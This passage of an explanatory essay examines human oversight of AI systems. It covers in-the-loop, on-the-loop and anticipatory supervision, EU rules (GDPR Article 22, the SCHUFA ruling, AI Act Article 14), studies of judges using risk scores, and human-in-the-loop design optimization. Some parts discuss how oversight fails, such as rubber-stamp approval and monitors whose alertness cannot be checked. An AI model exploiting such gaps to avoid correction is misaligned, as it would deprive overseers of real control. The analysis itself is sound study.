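| Afterwards ("asynchronous") | Reviews logs or audits results, then adjusts the system or has it retrained | None, but can change later decisions |
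| In advance ("anticipatory") | Sets limits and permissions before the system acts, and revises them after seeing how it behaves | Limits what the system can decide, without a judgment on the individual case |

Reviewing decisions afterwards is closest to the feedback loops of control engineering, but the delay is long. If a system makes 500 decisions a day and someone audits it weekly, a fault that starts just after one audit can affect 3,500 decisions before the next. Fixing the fault doesn't by itself correct the decisions already made.

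Baum and Laux distinguish "during" from "after" by whether the person can act before an output takes effect, however long that takes. They therefore count a review of a whole batch of decisions before release as delayed supervision during operation. This example fits their own definitions awkwardly, because the reviewer is a supervisor only if the batch goes out on schedule unless the reviewer objects. If the batch is held until the reviewer releases it, the reviewer is in the loop.

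Every design choice restricts what a system will later do, but Baum and Laux distinguish setting limits in advance from ordinary design by three features. The person setting the limits is acting on a system already in service, has a particular use in mind, and can inspect the results and revise the limits. For example, a bank might let a system approve loans of up to €5,000 by itself, look at the defaults after three months, and lower the limit to €3,000. A limit that nobody can revise during the system's life is part of the design.

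They expect this kind of supervision to matter most for agents, which may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for anyone to correct them case by case. Developers of agents already combine preset permissions with prompts that ask for approval. Preset limits only cover problems that someone has foreseen. A €3,000 ceiling, for example, would not stop a system from wrongly refusing small loans.

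### Hard cases

If a hiring system rejects an applicant only after a manager clicks "approve", the manager is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, even if they click without reading. The definition includes the word "effectively" because the system may have already calculated the rejection, but the rejection has no effect until the manager clicks. A person can therefore be in the loop and still do the job badly, and studies of reviewers suggest that people often do.

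The same problem affects a common assurance about AI in warfare, that a human makes the final decision. If an officer receives 240 machine-proposed targets in an eight-hour shift and has to approve each one before anyone can fire, the officer has two minutes per target. The assurance is true, because no strike happens without the officer's approval, but two minutes may not be enough to discover that a satellite image is out of date or that a warehouse has become a clinic. To judge whether the officer controls the strikes, an investigator would need details that the assurance omits: what information the officer had, how much time there was to check it, and what happened when the officer refused a target.

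An operator may watch a dashboard for an entire shift, see nothing wrong and never intervene. Because no output needed the operator's consent, Baum and Laux conclude that the watching made no causal difference to any of them. They still think it valuable, since the operator would have prevented a defective output had one appeared, and they regard such watchfulness as a large part of effective oversight. Good supervision is therefore hard to document. The system's record of decisions is the same whether the operator was alert or asleep, so an employer needs some other check, such as staging a fault to see whether the operator catches it.

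If a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If the car picks its own route around traffic and the driver can overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency the car brakes by itself, too fast for the driver to have either role. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres in two seconds, the shortest time that Bekey allows a jet pilot to adapt after a sudden failure. But a driver who can adjust how readily the brakes engage, perhaps within a range set by law, supervises the braking in advance.

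The same person thus has three roles, and "the car has a human in the loop" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the decision. A manufacturer could benefit from leaving this vague. It could say that a person is in the loop because the car won't move until somebody enters a destination, which is true of the decision to make the trip but irrelevant to braking.

An annotator who marked pedestrians in the car's training photographs falls outside these definitions, because Baum and Laux restrict them to systems in use and the deployed car runs without the annotator. The boundary is less clear when a company keeps retraining a system in service. A person who reviews last week's mistakes and has the model retrained on corrected labels is supervising it after the fact, even though they may do the same work on each item as the annotator.

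### When a person counts as an overseer

A person who approves decisions or is able to veto them does not necessarily reduce the risks. Baum and Laux therefore define a human overseer separately, as a person who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks". They admit that "substantially" is hard to define precisely, because there is no established measure of "safe enough".

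On their account, oversight is always a form of on-the-loop supervision, with added requirements of preparation, capacity and purpose. An employee who has to approve every decision is working inside the process, which is different from overseeing it. The same person can do both, as when a driver chooses the destination and watches how the car drives. But someone responsible for keeping cases moving has a reason not to stop them, and may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

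When no separate overseer is available, Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the conflict between the roles, though neither removes it. An organization can add independent people at other levels, such as a team that looks for patterns across thousands of decisions or one that checks compliance with the law. It can also design the system to show when the employee's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

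An overseer's judgment also needs some independence from the system. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment without it. An operator who watches warehouse robots through cameras probably could. They contrast this operator with a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can change its priorities and alarm thresholds. After long use, the clinician may have learned to recognize danger the way the system's model does. Even when overriding the system, the clinician then relies partly on its assessment of risk and may miss a patient's decline that the model would also miss.

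Supervising a running system isn't necessarily easier than approving its decisions. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which argued that automation often leaves people with harder work and less practice at it. Richard Smith had seen a version of this problem in 1967, which is why he wanted pilots to keep following a loop they might have to take over.

### "Solely automated" decisions in European law

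European law has rules that roughly correspond to each role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organization may make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

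The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by putting a person somewhere between the computer and the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out one version of this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

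If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it had made no automated decision, and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score, so she would have had nobody to ask. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needs to qualify for one of the exceptions.

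In its ruling, the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior, in which lenders almost always refused an applicant whose score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score that lenders treated as one consideration among several might not count as a decision.

Baum and Laux's definitions help explain the dispute, though they don't claim that the definitions settle it. A bank employee may well be in the loop when the loan is decided, but nobody is when the score is calculated. The two sides disagreed about what counted as the decision, and the Court treated the score as the decision because it largely determined what followed.

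The ruling doesn't settle what happens when an employee approves their employer's own automated decisions without reading them. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 address this case by requiring human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The wording of Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the member states' draft compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In October, the member states agreed on a position for negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

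### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a loan decision can fall under both laws. Systems used only for military purposes are outside the Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

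- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than the approval step that the wording of Article 22 seems to demand. In their view, Article 22 concerns whether a person was present. If a bank employee confirms 300 automated refusals a day, the refusals are no longer "solely" automated on a literal reading, although nothing has changed for the applicants. They see Article 14 as concerned with whether oversight can work. A trained supervisor who approves no individual decisions might notice that refusals in one district have doubled, suspect a data error and stop the system,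 which would protect applicants whose files no person has read.

The argument is persuasive about careless approval, but it compares a poor approver with a good supervisor. A careful approver can catch a single unfair refusal that doesn't show up in the totals. Under the 2018 guidelines, the 300 confirmations probably wouldn't satisfy Article 22. Article 14 mainly requires that effective oversight be possible, which doesn't ensure that the overseer is paying attention. Article 22 also gives the applicant a right to object, which Article 14's design requirements do not, and the two rules work better together than either does alone.

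Article 14 also doesn't fit Baum and Laux's categories exactly. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The two-person confirmation is an approval gate, but it appears under the heading "Human oversight". Article 14 calls for people who make decisions on a system's recommendations to be able to disregard them, so it treats some people in the loop as overseers. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to explain the Act's terms, and their claim that oversight is always external is best read as a proposal for clearer language.

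Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it leaves open who in a company should do the job, how many cases one person can handle and how to measure success. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, overstates this gap by complaining that nobody has said who the overseer should be or how companies are to comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 14 without changing its text. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

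Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they had published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. These would give developers an officially recognized way to show that they meet requirements such as Article 14.

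## Professionals who decide with an AI system's help

The EU's lawmakers started with AI systems and added people to oversee them, but in much professional work the people came first. Doctors prescribed drugs and judges set bail long before software advised them, and they could continue without it. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop" describes such arrangements backwards. They propose "AI-in-the-loop" for work in which a person runs the task and makes the decision with an AI system's help.

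### Who runs the task

Natarajan and colleagues compare two systems. One recommends videos. A person can correct its inappropriate picks or deliberately mislead it, and the system uses this input when it decides what to show. The other advises a physician who wants to prescribe oral steroids for a knee injury. It warns her that the patient has diabetes, which steroids can make worse. She might answer that relieving the patient's acute pain matters more. If the patient never mentioned the diabetes, she might change the prescription.

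Both systems respond to what a person tells them, but the recommender would keep choosing videos if nobody corrected it, while the physician would keep prescribing if the warnings stopped. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the AI system has control over the choice of videos and the physician has control over the prescribing.

Who has control affects where bias can enter. A recommender can pick up bias from its historical data or from the people who correct it, so its developers have to decide how far to trust those people. The physician's system can have biased data too. But the physician may also add bias by believing the warnings that fit her expectations and dismissing the rest, and examining the model alone won't reveal this.

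Control also affects how to measure success. A system that makes the decisions can reasonably be judged by its accuracy, but one that assists should be judged by what happens to the patients. Suppose a warning system flags 18 of every 20 dangerous prescriptions. If the physician would have caught 15 of the 20 herself, and the two that the system misses are among the other five, the system can prevent at most three more, and fewer if she ignores some warnings. Natarajan and colleagues therefore consider it essential to test such systems by removing components and measuring what changes, and to ask first whether the task needs an AI system.

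They sort tasks in six fields by the arrangement that suits each one. Four of the fields show the pattern:

| Field | AI system in charge, person helps | Person in charge, AI system helps |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting early signs of Alzheimer's disease in patient data | Choosing and adapting a treatment plan from the system's candidates |
| Finance | Flagging suspicious transactions, which people confirm | Settling an investment strategy with the help of market analyses |
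| Education | Grading assignments, while a teacher sets the policy and reviews uncertain cases | Revising lessons in light of the system's analysis of students' progress |
| Logistics | Forecasting shipping costs, while a manager corrects past mistakes | Deciding what to buy, using estimates of stock |

Some of these placements are debatable. If a bank freezes an account only after an analyst confirms the flag, the analyst seems to have as much say over the account as an adviser has over a portfolio. The placements depend partly on how well defined the task is, since Natarajan and colleagues think automation works best on clearly defined problems.

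Others had proposed the same reversal earlier. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, described "algorithm-in-the-loop" systems, which use computation to make up for weaknesses in human judgment. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman offered the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" in *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He complains that "human in the loop" often implies "a grudging acceptance of human control panels", as if a perfect system would need nobody. People work among supervisors, colleagues and staff, and they answer for the results, so he wants tools whose effects they can predict. A digital camera, for example, contains plenty of AI but still lets photographers get the picture they want. The slogan works better as a design aim than as a way to classify systems, since even an autopilot is "in the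 loop" in the control engineers' sense.

### Three definitions that disagree

A judge who consults a risk score before passing sentence is in the loop under Baum and Laux's causal definition. The same case is AI in the loop by Natarajan and colleagues' reasoning, because the judge runs the task and uses the score as an aid.

Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, use a third definition of human-in-the-loop, in which the AI system works alone and passes exceptions and doubtful cases to a person. They built a system for UK planning offices, which have to publish planning applications but must first remove personal information. The system suggests a title and date for each document, marks features on site plans, and lists names, addresses and signatures to black out. Nothing takes effect until an officer confirms it, an arrangement Malmqvist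 and Barber call AI-in-the-loop.

Applied to the same four arrangements, the definitions give different answers:

| Arrangement | Causal definition | Definition by who runs the task | Definition by escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge reads a risk score, then passes sentence | Human-in-the-loop | AI-in-the-loop | AI-in-the-loop |
| A planning officer confirms each redaction | Human-in-the-loop | AI-in-the-loop | AI-in-the-loop |
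| A system settles routine cases and refers doubtful ones | Human-in-the-loop for the referred cases only | Human-in-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop |
| A video recommender takes corrections | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop | Unclear, unless the system asks for help |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes the current usage to three traditions that have merged. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the weapons debate the person authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's input helps to train the model. The planning officer does some of each. A careful officer prevents leaks of private data, and the officer must approve every redaction. To improve, the system also sends uncertain cases for extra human review. Natarajan and colleagues treat this technique, active learning, as a typical human-in-the-loop method, although the builders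 call their system AI-in-the-loop.

Each definition suits a different job. The causal definition helps an engineer or a lawyer because it specifies what happens when the person is absent. The definition based on who runs the task helps someone planning an evaluation decide whether to measure the model or the person's decisions. The escalation definition helps a manager estimate how many people to assign. If a system handles 950 of 1,000 documents and refers 50, the manager needs enough people to review 50. The weakness is that the system has to recognize its own doubtful cases, and no person sees a confident mistake among the 950.

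### Measuring the decision as well as the model

In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish three questions, each needing its own evidence: whether a risk score predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether it improves judges' decisions. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment was an early attempt to answer the third.

US courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Green and Chen trained a model of this kind on data about defendants whom courts had released. They then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read profiles of 25 defendants from a pool of 500 and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%. About 300 of the participants, chosen at random, also saw the model's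 estimates.

Participants earned more for better estimates, according to the formula

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (\text{estimate} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if not. A false positive is a prediction of trouble, using a 50% threshold, for someone who caused none.

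| Source of the estimates | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Showing people the score closed about 59% of the gap between their reward and the model's. Testing only the model would have overstated the reward people achieved with the score, putting it at 0.807.

The experiment also exposed a bias of the kind Natarajan and colleagues later described. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the shift in people's estimates towards the score, divided by the gap between the score and the estimate people made without it. If people alone estimate 40%, the score is 60%, and people who see it estimate 52%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, but when the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, it was 0.68 for black defendants and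 0.54 for white defendants. The model didn't use race. The difference arose from how people used its output, so no test of the model alone could have found it.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen later compared ways of presenting a score, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loans. In the court task, people alone averaged 0.750, people shown the score 0.774, and the model 0.803. People did best when they made their own estimate, then saw the score and revised their estimate, which raised the average to 0.782. This method also cut the racial gap in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Explaining the model's predictions made no significant difference. Telling people the true outcome after each case made their predictions worse, apparently because they began to answer 0% or 100% too often.

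Someone who answered 30% for every defendant in the second experiment, without reading any profiles, would have earned an average reward of 0.781, because about 32% of the defendants violated their release. Most participants did worse than that, even with help. They were laypeople working briefly on an unfamiliar task, and Green and Chen warn against assuming that judges behave the same way.

### A trial in real bail hearings

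Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied actual hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool, uses age and criminal history to produce risk scores, and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases, which the researchers chose at random, and did not see it in the other 943.

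Researchers running such a trial can't count how many people received cash bail needlessly, because nobody learns how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment lets them compare two groups' error rates without knowing either rate. Suppose two similar groups of 1,000 defendants each contain the same unknown number, *N*, who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of those *N* defendants in one group and 620 in the other, the needless cash bails number *N* − 600 and *N* − 620. The second group has 20 fewer, whatever *N* is.

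The recommendation didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Used alone, it would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for more people who didn't need it. In Green and Chen's study, by contrast, the model predicted better than the people. The two studies used different tools, and a judge has experience and case details that a Mechanical Turk worker lacks. How a model compares with people in one setting is evidently a poor guide to how it will compare in another.

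### When the professional usually follows the advice

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats routine approval as no oversight at all. The same worry applies to AI-in-the-loop, because a physician who accepts every suggestion makes the decisions in name only.

Courts have relied on the professional's discretion anyway. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges see a risk score at sentencing but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Green and Chen ask why judges should see the score if they can't use it for those decisions. Their participants couldn't tell how accurate the model was, which a person would need to know to use discretion well.

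Frequent agreement with a system's recommendations doesn't prove that the professional has no real control. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. When the judge saw the recommendation and disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, rejecting recommended cash bail 162 times and imposing cash bail against the recommendation 70 times. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find a similar pattern across the research on courts, with frequent overrides, modest effects at most and no sign of over-reliance. However, the good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

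The planning system is harder to judge. In a controlled test before the pilot, users accepted 92% of its suggestions, and the typical time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. They may have checked carefully and found the suggestions correct, or they may have accepted them without checking. To find out, Malmqvist and Barber could plant wrong suggestions and count how many are accepted. Even perfect checking of the list would miss some items, because the system found 97% of names and 92% of signatures. An officer would have to notice the missing signatures, about 80 in every 1,000, in the document itself.

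An override can also be a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

Natarajan and colleagues partly answer the worry about empty control by arguing that the two arrangements are usually nested within one job. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined task that a system can do, while the physician still makes the diagnosis. Software engineers can likewise let a program scan code for faults and still decide what to build. On this view, a physician who always accepts the interaction warnings has delegated only a small part of the job and still controls the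 diagnosis.

A professional who delegates a score to an AI system keeps the decision only if it depends on more than the score. A lender that almost always refuses applicants with low credit scores has delegated the loan decision too, as the court recognized in the SCHUFA ruling. In some US courts, a judge deciding bail may consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again, so a judge who adopts the risk score has delegated nearly the whole decision. At sentencing, the judge must also weigh deterrence and what punishment the crime deserves, which a risk score does not determine.

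## Designers who judge an algorithm's proposals

In some design work, an algorithm proposes a version of the product, a person tries or judges it, and the response determines what the algorithm proposes next. Researchers call this human-in-the-loop optimization. The software acts on the person's response, whereas a judge who reads a risk score decides after the software has given its advice. The process is closer to a control engineer's feedback loop than most others called "human-in-the-loop", because the person's response changes the next proposal within seconds or minutes. Unlike a pilot, who is the controller in the loop, the designer works more like the sensor, and the algorithm is the controller.

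### Breeding designs and choosing between them

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm creates a population of candidates, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and makes the next generation by mixing and altering the best. Nobody has a good formula for beauty, so in interactive evolution a person replaces the fitness function and picks the parents by eye. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) traces most such systems to Richard Dawkins's Blind Watchmaker program. Their main weakness is that users tire after a few generations, but evolution needs many. Some systems let users continue from designs that other people have bred. Others breed only one class of image, such as faces or shoes, in the hope of shortening the search.

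A program can also learn what the user likes and use that to make better proposals. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, applied this approach to photo editing with 12 colour controls. Even five settings per control would give 244 million combinations. Their program shows a grid of versions of the photo. The user clicks the best one, zooms in on similar versions and clicks again, and after a few rounds the program builds a new grid around the chosen version. The user doesn't need to know what each control, such as "shadows (red)", does.

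The program has designers choose between proposals because people are bad at giving consistent scores. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, note that a person's rating scale drifts over time and that early examples anchor it. Someone who gives the first animation 8 out of 10 may have little room left when much better ones appear. The program converts the choices into estimated scores using a formula closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to train chatbots.

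Choices also have drawbacks, because each one carries little information and people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people judge text summaries and image colours through six different interfaces. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people rank them, with larger gaps between options to show stronger preferences. Their interfaces also accept "I don't know" as an answer, which most optimization methods don't allow.

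### How Bayesian optimization chooses the next trial

Human trials are slow, so the algorithm has to learn a lot from each one. Bayesian optimization is the usual method. After a few starting trials, it repeats four steps:

1. It builds a statistical model that predicts the score of every possible design and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. It applies a rule, called the acquisition function, to pick the design most worth trying next.
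3. A person tries or judges that design, which produces a new score or preference.
4. It adds the result to the data and updates the model.

The model is normally a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs get similar scores. Suppose that, before any trials, it predicts a score of 0 for every design, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. One design then scores 0.5. In a common version of the model, the prediction for a design one unit away rises to 0.30 and its spread narrows to 0.80. Three units away, the prediction is still almost 0 and the spread almost 1, because the trial gives almost no information about designs that different. Developers set the size of a unit to match how quickly scores change across the range of designs.

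A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - f^{+})\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\phi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu - f^{+}}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the predicted score, *σ* its spread and *f*<sup>+</sup> the best score so far. Φ(*Z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *Z*, and *φ*(*Z*) is the height of the curve at *Z*. If the best score so far is 0.68, two candidates might compare as follows:

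| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Spread | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance of beating 0.68 | 66% | 34% |
| Average gain if it does | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Expected improvement | 0.03 | 0.05 |

An algorithm may try a little-known design even though it will probably turn out worse than the one the designer already has. Trying little-known designs is called exploration, and refining known good ones is called exploitation. A designer who expects each proposal to be better than the last may mistake exploration for a malfunction.

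The procedure resembles active learning, in which a program picks the items that a person labels. But active learning aims to make a model accurate in general, while a designer only needs the model to be accurate near the best design. Brochu and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by having five people search for a target among 38 images of materials. In each round, people chose which of two images looked more like the target. One was always the current favourite, and the program picked the other. People needed 8.6 rounds on average when the program picked by expected improvement, 17.9 when it picked the image with the most uncertain prediction, and 18.4 when it picked at random.

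### An experiment with forty novice designers

These methods save trials. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) examined what it is like to design with them, in an experiment with 40 novice designers, most of them master's students. The designers tuned a technique for touching distant objects in virtual reality, in which the virtual hand follows the real one up to a certain distance, then stretches ahead of it. Four adjustable parameters set where the stretching begins, how strong it is, when a vibration signals contact, and how strong the vibration is. A good design lets the user reach targets quickly without overshooting them, but these goals tend to conflict.

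Twenty participants searched for designs on their own. They could use sliders to try any setting informally, and could request a formal evaluation, in which they reached for 36 targets while the system measured time and overshoot. They had up to an hour to choose three designs. The other 20 formally evaluated 40 designs that the system selected, the first ten at random and the rest by Bayesian optimization. They then picked three from those that no other tested design beat on both speed and accuracy. All participants were tested again on their final three.

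| Measure | Own search | Led by the optimizer | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Time per target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Support for creativity | 75.3 | 65.4 | Yes |
| Expressiveness (part of creativity) | 44.9 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 57.6 | 49.6 | No |

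The optimizer-led group also reported much less agency (the sense of conducting the design themselves) and less ownership of the result. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with their designs or their confidence in them.

To measure coverage, Chan and colleagues divided the range of possible designs into 16 or 81 equal boxes and counted how many contained a design that the participant had tried. The optimizer-led group covered about one and a half times as much as the people who searched for themselves, though they tried only 40 designs each and the others averaged 271. People who searched for themselves tended to stay near an early favourite, which designers call fixation. One participant said that starting again "would be another long investment". Some of the wider coverage did not depend on the optimizer's choices, because ten designs scattered at random before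 it had chosen anything would land in seven or eight of the 16 boxes on average.

Interviews help explain the ratings. One participant wanted a smaller gap between vibration and contact but had no way to ask for it. Another wanted to skip designs that obviously wouldn't work. Several were confused when a proposal was suddenly worse than the previous one, and some blamed their own performance. The optimizer learned only from measured speed and overshoot, so participants' opinions didn't affect the search. They used their judgment at the end, when they had to choose three designs from an average of 3.3.

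The result on quality is less certain than the result on agency. The optimizer-led group overshot less but was slower, and relative to the variation between participants the two differences are similar in size (about 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations). Chan and colleagues observe that people searching for themselves favoured speed over accuracy, so the groups' designs may differ partly in how they trade one for the other, and not only in quality. Because participants tested their own final designs, practice may also explain some of the optimizer-led group's accuracy. That group spent 78 minutes on the task, compared with 52 for the others, and reached for 1,440 targets in formal evaluations, compared with about 450 for the others, who also did informal tests.

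Chan and colleagues also note that they studied a single task whose goals were easy to observe, and that differences between the people in the two groups could have affected the results, because each person used only one method. They chose novices, whom they expected to benefit most. An expert might start closer to a good design and might mind being overruled more. They conclude only that optimization can help novices when agency isn't critical.

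### Giving control back to the designer

The participants could not influence the search, so that restriction, rather than optimization itself, may have caused their loss of agency. Later systems relax the restriction. *FontCraft* (2025), partly in response to Chan and colleagues' findings, lets people steer a search for a typeface with text and other references. In *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization* (2024), Mo and colleagues let designers mark regions that the optimizer should avoid. They report designs about as good as those from an optimizer without designer input, reached more efficiently and with much higher engagement.

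*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets designers make requests in ordinary language, such as asking for a design that puts speed before accuracy. An optimizer generates eight promising candidates, and a language model picks the one that best fits the request and explains why. Designers can also adjust the design themselves with sliders. Eighteen people with experience related to interface design, 11 of them practitioners, used three methods, each on a different web application: this system, manual sliders and an optimizer they couldn't influence.

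The cooperative system restored participants' sense of agency to about the level of manual design, and 12 of the 18 participants preferred it. Its results were better than those of manual design on average, but not significantly, and the optimizer alone still found better sets of designs. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the language model sometimes passes over the candidate with the highest acquisition value because another fits the request better.

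That loss may be partly an artefact of the experiment, because formulas scored the designs and no users tested them. A designer's knowledge of how people read a map or notice an icon could help only where it agreed with the formulas. For example, a designer's request for larger text to help older readers would count as a loss unless the formulas rewarded it. The formulas also had a single smooth peak for each goal, which suits Bayesian optimization.

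A second study, with 12 people, compared requests in ordinary language with Mo and colleagues' forbidden regions. Making requests took less mental effort, but participants felt more in charge when they set the regions. The quality of the designs didn't differ significantly. One participant said the system with regions felt as if it "was really listening". This is probably because people can see that a forbidden region stays forbidden, but can't easily tell whether a language model has followed a request.

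Designers can also decide how much each source of judgment counts. *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues, 2026) presents Muse, a tool that keeps a separate model of each source, such as the designer's taste and a simulation of where readers look on a chart. Muse adds up the models' predictions using weights that the designer sets. Suppose the taste model scores chart A at 0.9 and chart B at 0.6, while the simulation model scores them at 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the designer's taste counts for 80%, A wins by 0.80 to 0.64. The tool also shows where the sources disagree, which a single combined score would hide.

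Fifteen designers used Muse with and without the simulator. Their ratings did not differ significantly, although in interviews most preferred having the simulator and said it gave them confidence. That confidence is a little worrying because many didn't understand what the simulator measured. Fernandes Junior and colleagues call the participants experienced, but they needed only one course or project in interaction design to qualify. The study had no manual condition, so we can't tell from it whether Muse avoids the loss of agency that Chan and colleagues found.

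These studies suggest that designers can use an optimizer without giving up their sense of agency. It is less clear whether keeping that sense of agency reduces performance, since Niwa and colleagues found a reduction but Mo and colleagues did not. None of the studies compares experienced professionals working alone with the same professionals led by an optimizer on a real product.

### Answering for one design

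A designer choosing between two images does much the same thing as a rater choosing between two chatbot answers. But the designer can inspect and reject the one photograph, chart or touch technique that results, while the rater will never see the thousands of later answers their choices influence.

An annotator can also break the labeling instructions, whereas someone tuning their own photograph can hardly be wrong about which version they like. They can change their mind, though, and most of these methods assume that they won't. When Fernandes Junior and colleagues moved the ideal design every ten steps in a simulation, both their optimizer and the standard one struggled to follow it. When designers work for other people, their own taste is only a guide to what those people need. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) therefore combines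 designers' preferences with a requirement on how often viewers click.

The designer also has to answer for the product, and leading the search may help prepare them to do so. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, people who searched for themselves said some of their effort went into working out what each parameter did. The optimizer-led group had much less of that work to do and may have learned less, though one member said that trying good and bad designs had been instructive. The experiment did not test how well either group could explain its designs.

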